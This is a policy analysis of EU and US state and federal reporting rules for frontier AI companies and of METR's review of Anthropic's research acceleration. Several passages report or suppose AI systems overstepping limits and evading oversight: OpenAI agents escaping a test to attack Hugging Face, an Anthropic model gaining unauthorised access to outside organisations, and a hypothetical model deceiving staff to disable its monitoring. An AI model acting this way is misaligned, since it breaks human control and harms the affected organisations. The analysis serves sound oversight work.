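| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The company updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The AI Office also receives the model specification, including how the model should rank conflicting instructions, which requests it should refuse, and the standing instructions the company gives it. Officials who know how a company intended its model to behave can more easily tell a malfunction from a design choice.

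### The "state of the art" standard

A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, so the Code requires frameworks, tests and methods of estimating risk to be at least "state of the art". The AI Futures blog takes this to mean roughly that a company must do at least as well as its peers. The Code defines the term more strictly, as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. It defines best practice as the methods that companies accept as the best.

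The blog describes a hoped-for ratchet effect. If every company used a test that catches 40 percent of misaligned models, and one developed a test that catches 80 percent, the AI Office could ask the others why they still use the weaker test. Once they had all switched, the next improvement would raise the standard again.

The ratchet works only if companies can learn about each other's methods. The AI Office can see every company's reports, but it has to protect trade secrets, so it may not be able to share the details of a better test. The standard also applies more directly to measuring risk than to limiting it. Risk tiers, safeguards and security measures only have to be "appropriate", a looser term that ordinary best practice can satisfy. Companies could therefore get better at measuring a risk while still accepting as much of it as before.

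### One model from training to release

A company might train its first model above the threshold, start using it for its own AI research in May, and release it in Europe in September.

| Date | What the company does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Notifies the Commission that the rules cover its model | The notification |
| March 1 | Approves its framework, on the last permitted day | The framework and its forecasts, within five business days |
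| March and April | Runs quick tests at set points during training | No routine report |
| May 1 | Starts using the model for its own research | No routine report |
| June to August | Completes its full risk assessment, with outside evaluators | No routine report |
| September 1 | Releases the model in Europe | The model report |
| October 10 | Discovers that hackers have stolen the model | A first incident report by October 15 |
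| March 1 of the next year | Reviews the model six months after release | An updated model report, unless an exception applies |

Officials learn from the September report how the company has been using the model, including to develop other models. By then, the model has been doing research for four months and may have helped to train its successor. The AI Office could have asked for information earlier, but it would have needed a reason.

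A company's report is normally due by the day of release. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith, but it must still send an interim report straight away, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The AI Futures blog describes only this exception when it says that companies have to send their results within three weeks of release. The blog supports the delay on the grounds that a rushed safety team would write a worse report.

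### Models used only inside the company

Several of the Code's duties apply to internal deployment. A company's framework must take account of the models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. The company must keep assessing risks throughout a model's life, and the rule against proceeding when the risk is unacceptable also covers the company's own use of the model.

A company must submit a model report only if it releases the model in Europe. The full risk assessment is also due before release, so a company that never released a model might run only the lighter tests, unless their results called for more. The AI Futures blog concludes that European officials would probably know nothing about a secret model doing AI research, though it concedes that they might infer its existence from the company's forecasts.

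That is slightly too pessimistic for a company that still sells other models. In its report on a released model, the company has to describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI, and how more advanced models may differ. The company normally has to update this report every six months for its most capable released models. Officials could therefore get a rough description of an internal model before they got any test results.

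However, the company can skip the six-month update if the released model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. A company that left its public model alone and put all its effort into an internal one could use this exception, and officials would stop getting updates on its plans as the gap between the two models grew. It would still have to report serious incidents and keep its framework up to date, but Europe may not be able to enforce even these duties during a takeoff.

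### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Companies' duties had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them until then. Companies have until 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives both dates. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, until December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone enforcement for the most advanced models. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content depicting people without their consent.

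The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3 percent would be €1.5 billion.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can use these powers. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, including the weights and source code, and can tell the company to turn off logs that would record what the evaluators were doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is preliminary evidence that the company has broken the law.

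Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for this work had only 36 staff when the powers took effect. The Commission had also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June to advise it.

The powers took effect less than two weeks after news that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). According to a Euractiv headline from that period, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, so his complaint may have been that the blog post came before the notification.

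On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission left out some companies because it had already been in close contact with them. The AI Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public.

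In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. One case was the attack on Hugging Face, and the other involved an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. They did not mean that the Commission had found either company in breach of the law.

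The investigation depends on whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the dispute. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, argued that the Act clearly exempts development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined AI agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but said it could once a model had escaped and affected the European market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the official's reading would cover that attack.

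Even on the official's reading, the AI Office might have no power over a model that stayed securely inside the company and was used only to speed up its research. The office has started to look at closer oversight. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of the most capable models, a phrase that usually refers to evaluators who work inside a company. Such evaluators could see an internal model months before a model report was due, but the Code doesn't currently require companies to admit them before releasing a model.

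## What do American states and the federal government require?

In the United States, AGI companies' legal duties to plan and disclose come from the states. No federal statute requires a company to report dangerous capabilities. California passed the first of these state laws in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it.

### The origin of California's law

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He commissioned a group of experts to advise on what the state should do instead, and their California Report on Frontier AI Policy appeared in June 2025. The experts recommended more transparency and testing of models by independent specialists, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, wrote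 a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026.

The experts called their approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to carry out SB 53, explains that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later legislation. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims.

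SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement in July 2025 that companies hire an outside evaluator, then removed it from the final text. Companies only have to disclose the extent to which they used one. The law also gives officials no general power to inspect a model or demand test results, a power the European AI Office now has.

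### Which companies SB 53 covers

The law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes operations used for later improvements, so a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its first training run becomes a frontier model if the company uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it.

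The main duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This exempts start-ups, but it could also exempt an AGI company that relied on investors' money and used its best models only for research. Such a company would not need a safety framework or have to report on its internal use of those models. It would still have to report incidents, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

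Better training methods could also exempt a model from the law. Suppose a company's AI makes training ten times as efficient. If a model would once have needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations, an equally capable one would then need 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. Such gains are most likely during a takeoff. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

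### What companies must publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, precautions, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. It must also explain how the company reviews the risks before it uses a model extensively in-house, and how it deals with the risk that such a model will get around human oversight.

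The framework has to deal only with catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A frontier model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
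- by escaping the control of its developer or user

Automated research isn't on this list, so a company has to plan for it only if it could lead to one of these harms, for example if a research model might disable its own monitoring.

SB 53 lets a company choose its own thresholds and never requires a pause. The company has to follow its own framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its toughest promise in February 2026, and the law allowed this. In a takeoff, a company could loosen a rule and act on the change the same day, and outsiders might not see the new version for up to 30 days.

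In California, a company that releases a new frontier model must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why. California's officials get the same version as the public, whereas the European AI Office gets a fuller one.

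Officials can learn little about a takeoff from the transparency report because a company only has to publish one when it deploys a model. Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to someone else. A company never has to publish a report on a model that only its own researchers use, even if that model does most of the research.

### What companies must tell the state in confidence

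Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. This is the part of the law most relevant to a takeoff because, unlike the European model report, the summary is due even if the company never releases the model.

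The summary might still be uninformative. The law doesn't specify what an assessment has to measure, so a company that considered its research model safe could send a few reassuring paragraphs without mentioning that the model was doing half of the company's research or had doubled the pace of progress. Of the eight kinds of information that would help officials see a takeoff coming, SB 53 requires parts of two, security and incidents. Unlike the European Code, it doesn't require forecasts.

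State officials may also have trouble sharing what they learn with the federal government. The law allows the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general to pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. That provision doesn't mention the summaries on internal use, and under another provision only staff with a specific need to know can see them. The Office of Emergency Services could therefore have the earliest official sign of a takeoff without clear authority to show it to the federal agencies that would have to respond.

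Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, including theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
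- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

If a foreign state stole the world's most capable model, the company might not have to report it, because the theft might hurt nobody. The European Code does require companies to report such thefts. The most useful reporting requirement in a takeoff covers a research model that sabotages its own oversight, even if nobody has been hurt. But the requirement applies only if the company catches the model and judges that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

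### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. A researcher who noticed that AI had taken over the whole team's work might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report breaches of SB 53.

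The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. An employee who sues has to show that whistleblowing probably contributed to the company's decision to fire or punish them. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to any employee who files a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. A report that accuses a director or officer need not be shared with that person.

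The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its risks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. The fine would do little to deter a company that expected to gain billions by reaching full automation first. Such a company might care more about the publicity of a lawsuit or what investors would conclude from one.

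SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract. If the federal government brought a takeoff project under its supervision, as happens in some scenarios, California might learn less about it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly independent audits, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. The amended law, which she signed on March 27, 2026, dropped the ban, the audits and a section protecting whistleblowers, and cut the maximum fine to $3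 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

Most of what remains matches SB 53, but New York's officials have more power to extend it. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), creates an office in the state's financial regulator and lets it write rules, including further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to ask for figures on automated research without waiting for a new law. It must also approve any alternative to the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the company decides. The law expressly allows the office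 to share the summaries with other governments, which fills the gap in California's law.

New York's law is also narrower because it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It would not cover a research model that stayed entirely in California, though a company with researchers in New York City might find it hard to keep the model out of the state.

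Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law requires a yearly independent audit, a requirement that New York removed. The auditor can read unredacted documents and checks whether the company has followed the law, including its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

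The audit also has to examine whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power. The AI Futures Project doubted that a regulator could judge this from outside, and an auditor who can interview staff and read internal records has a better chance. But because the auditor checks compliance, a company with a weak plan could pass, and the auditor would have no duty to find out how fast its research was moving.

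The audits may also start too late. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). If AI can replace a company's entire research staff in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the first audit will come after that change.

Illinois sets the same fines as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The three laws use the same definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk. They differ mainly in the following ways.

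| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
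| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every 3 months, or as the company reasonably decides | Every 3 months, or as agreed with the office | Every 3 months, or as agreed with the agency |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

To see how these duties would work in practice, suppose that the example company from the European timeline goes through the same events in 2027 and that all three laws apply. Suppose also that on June 10 its staff catch the model deceiving them in order to disable part of its monitoring.

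| Date | Event | What California receives | What New York and Illinois receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | The company starts using the model for research | Nothing that day | Nothing that day |
| June 10 | Staff catch the model disabling its monitoring | An incident report by June 25, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | The same report by June 13 |
| Summer | The next three-month summary falls due | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same |
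| September 1 | The company releases the model | The public transparency report | The same |
| October 10 | The company discovers that hackers have stolen the model, but nobody is hurt | Nothing | Nothing |

State officials would hear about this internal model months before its release, which the European Code doesn't guarantee. But the report might contain only the company's conclusion that the risk was acceptable. If the model behaved well and did research very quickly, officials might receive nothing that revealed a takeoff.

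### Early access for the federal government

The Trump administration generally opposed regulation of AI development, but it briefly reconsidered because of Claude Mythos Preview. After seeing the model's hacking abilities in April 2026, the White House explored reviewing the most capable models before release, according to CSIS. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process for releasing models "after they've been proven safe".

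The executive order issued on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), was much weaker. It set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their models before release. CAISI, the federal testing office, also extended its early-access agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Unlike the state laws, early access lets federal officials test a model themselves instead of reading a company's summary. If they tested its research skills, they could find out whether it could take over much of the company's work. They wouldn't necessarily learn whether it already had, how much computing power the company was giving it, or what the company planned to build next.

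A release is also a poor trigger for government access in a takeoff. In the earlier lead-time example, access one month before release would give officials 9 months of warning instead of 8, just enough for a 9-month response. At double speed they would have 3 months instead of 2, which is too short even for a government that could respond in 5. They would get no warning about a purely internal model, or from a company that declined to take part.

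Ten days after the order, the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and the newly released Fable. Officials could act quickly because they knew about both models and existing law already gave them the power. The directive did not, however, help them learn about the next model.

### The White House accord and the Clayton task force

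On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the text, it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

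The accord could improve decisions inside companies, because directors would hear about weak controls from someone other than the chief executive. But the auditors send their reports to the board, so officials might not learn of a problem that an auditor had found. Dario Amodei said at the White House that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

Five days later, Trump announced a federal task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The report is due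 around February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement.

The group's membership is useful in one respect because it includes several of the agencies that would need to receive a warning. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports directly to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious groups.

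However, consultation depends on what companies choose to share. Under the announcement, the group must write a report, but companies don't have to send it regular figures on automated research. The report could also date quickly, because at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 120 days contain about eight months of normal progress. The White House also seems to want the exercise to lead to limits on regulation, judging by Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

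### The dispute over displacing state law

The administration and its allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, an executive order created a group to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws. But as the law firm Cooley noted that month, the state laws on frontier models remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

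The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would meet part of this request by creating a federal framework and displacing state rules on model development for three years.

There is a reasonable case for a single national law. States had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 by July 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), and companies want to avoid complying with many different sets of rules. A federal agency would also be better placed than a state emergency office to receive warnings of a takeoff, because it could cover every company in the country, compare companies' reports with classified intelligence, and alert the people able to respond.

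The complaint that state rules conflict applies less to frontier models than to AI in general. The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their text, so a company can write one framework for all three. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the laws appear to be coordinated. CSIS argues that the states have been useful places to test regulation, because stricter bills such as SB 1047 failed and milder ones became law, and that Congress should build on the results. It found that state laws, European rules and company commitments already agree on four basic measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and precautions.

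A federal law that required only those four measures would leave officials less able to see a takeoff than they are now. The four leave out the three-month summaries on internal use, which are the only routine reports in American law about unreleased models. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so California would stop receiving the summaries. The Illinois audits might never start, since they aren't due until 2028.

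Three years is also a long time on current forecasts. If the draft took effect in mid-2027, states could not fill a gap in the federal rules until mid-2030, well after the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation. California legislators, who introduced further bills in December 2026, would have to wait. But if a federal law required ARI's quarterly figures on automated research, officials would learn far more from it than from all three state laws together, and they would lose little if it displaced those laws.

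State laws already include a less risky way to avoid duplication. California and New York can let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following federal rules that are at least as strict. Illinois can do the same for its whole law, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. Congress could apply this principle more widely by ending each state duty only once an equivalent federal duty is in force. Companies would then file one report instead of three, with no gap in reporting.

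## Have the duties produced better plans and real visibility?

These duties are new. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European AI Office could not enforce its rules until August. Companies have produced many safety documents since then, but the best public evidence that AI research was speeding up came from an investigation that no law required. Officials may know more than the public, because companies send California confidential summaries every three months.

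### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave a small team from METR, an outside evaluator, 11 weeks of access to internal data so that the team could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, records of staffing and of the computing power used for training, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The access went further than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

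The date each model became available to most Anthropic employees was especially useful, because METR could use it to put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as publicly released ones.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. In the main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but this estimate changes a lot with the method.

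| Analysis | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Main analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the team, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

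A factor of 1.1 is hardly any acceleration, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it was. The index by itself is therefore fairly weak evidence. The team's confidence came largely from other evidence, most of which Anthropic did not let it publish. The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right, and this excludes much of research.

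METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Tadepalli gives much more of the credit to computing power for experiments. Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

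If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimated how much. Suppose that better methods and more computing power each normally account for half of progress, and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Methods then have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

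0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI adds only labour, a threefold speed-up requires 9 times as much labour (3 squared). Cotra's own range was roughly 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration and perhaps 10 by the autumn, because each new improvement takes more work to find. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's estimate, but both figures are rough. Staff voted with emoji, and METR gave the results little weight.

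### What Anthropic redacted

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

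Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic and serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with much of METR's assessment in a post on X. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's redactions cover some of what a government would most want to know. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which bears directly on how long officials have to prepare. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

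Anthropic's reason is good grounds for keeping the evidence from rivals, since a description of what speeds up research could speed up everyone's, but it is much weaker grounds for withholding it from officials who can protect trade secrets. The European AI Office could demand such material, but SB 53 gives California no similar power. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

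The episode also shows how little outsiders could learn from released models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at those models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Recent internal models made that argument much weaker and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies this question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Officials who relied on public information would probably have done no better.

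### The August risk report

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR could read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

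In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic set its threshold at 2. The public statement was consistent with the company's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was. If a company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it has crossed a threshold, its best guess is "not yet", but officials would want to know about the 40 percent because their preparations take months. SB 53's penalty for materially false statements probably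 wouldn't help, since a rounded-down summary of an uncertain estimate isn't clearly false.

The correction also came late. METR published its review on November 5, 113 days after July 15. If progress were twice as fast as normal, that delay would equal more than seven months of normal progress.

METR had found different problems in Anthropic's February report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was released. It criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By autumn, METR thought such a speed-up was probably happening.

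These reviews appear to have improved the reports. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version of the February report, and Anthropic later widened its threshold to include acceleration short of full automation. But METR's review came out in May and covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although selected organisations had been using the more capable Mythos Preview since April.

Anthropic's reports still contain information that readers would not otherwise have. In August, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of these reports but concluded that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Even so, Anthropic, a fairly open company, presented its most important number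 in a reassuring way, and a more secretive company could publish far less informative reports and still meet the legal requirements.

### Outside access by invitation

METR could compare the public and private versions because Anthropic invited it to review them. The terms of such invitations varied a lot within a few months. METR (2026) wrote its summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, was based only on the company's internal report.

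| METR's work, by date of publication | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days of testing | Could edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 20 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review; made no redactions |
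| Assessment of research acceleration, November 5 | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |

In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees workspace in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools. It kept the right to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement is close to the embedded evaluation that some legislators want to require.

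METR's access grew as the acceleration became clearer, which counts against the fear that companies will always exclude outsiders when the stakes rise. METR also publicly criticised the company that hosted it. But an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, which can change the conditions of access or stop inviting it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

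Voluntary access is also likely to miss the companies that most need checking. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. METR also lists Amazon as a past partner in such pilots, but does not list xAI. The November assessment covered only Anthropic, so officials could not learn from it whether research at OpenAI or Google was also accelerating.

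### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got past internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face. METR later published a brief investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that American law has no general requirement to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

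It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack to California. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident need a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, which an attack on a software platform would not normally cause. That leaves the category for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and applying it raises three questions:

- **Did the agents deceive OpenAI?** Getting past a control does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone.
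- **Does the exemption for tests apply?** SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. If OpenAI was testing some other ability, the exemption might not apply.
- **Did the episode show a materially greater catastrophic risk?** OpenAI would have made the first judgement on this itself.

IFP concluded that the law did not require disclosure. These reports are confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing. If people can't agree on whether such a serious escape must be reported, companies are likely to leave many smaller ones unreported.

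Other laws cover parts of the problem. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state also requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. These laws protect investors and customers, so a company might not have to report a model's escape that leaked no personal data and cost little money, even if it revealed a lot about the model.

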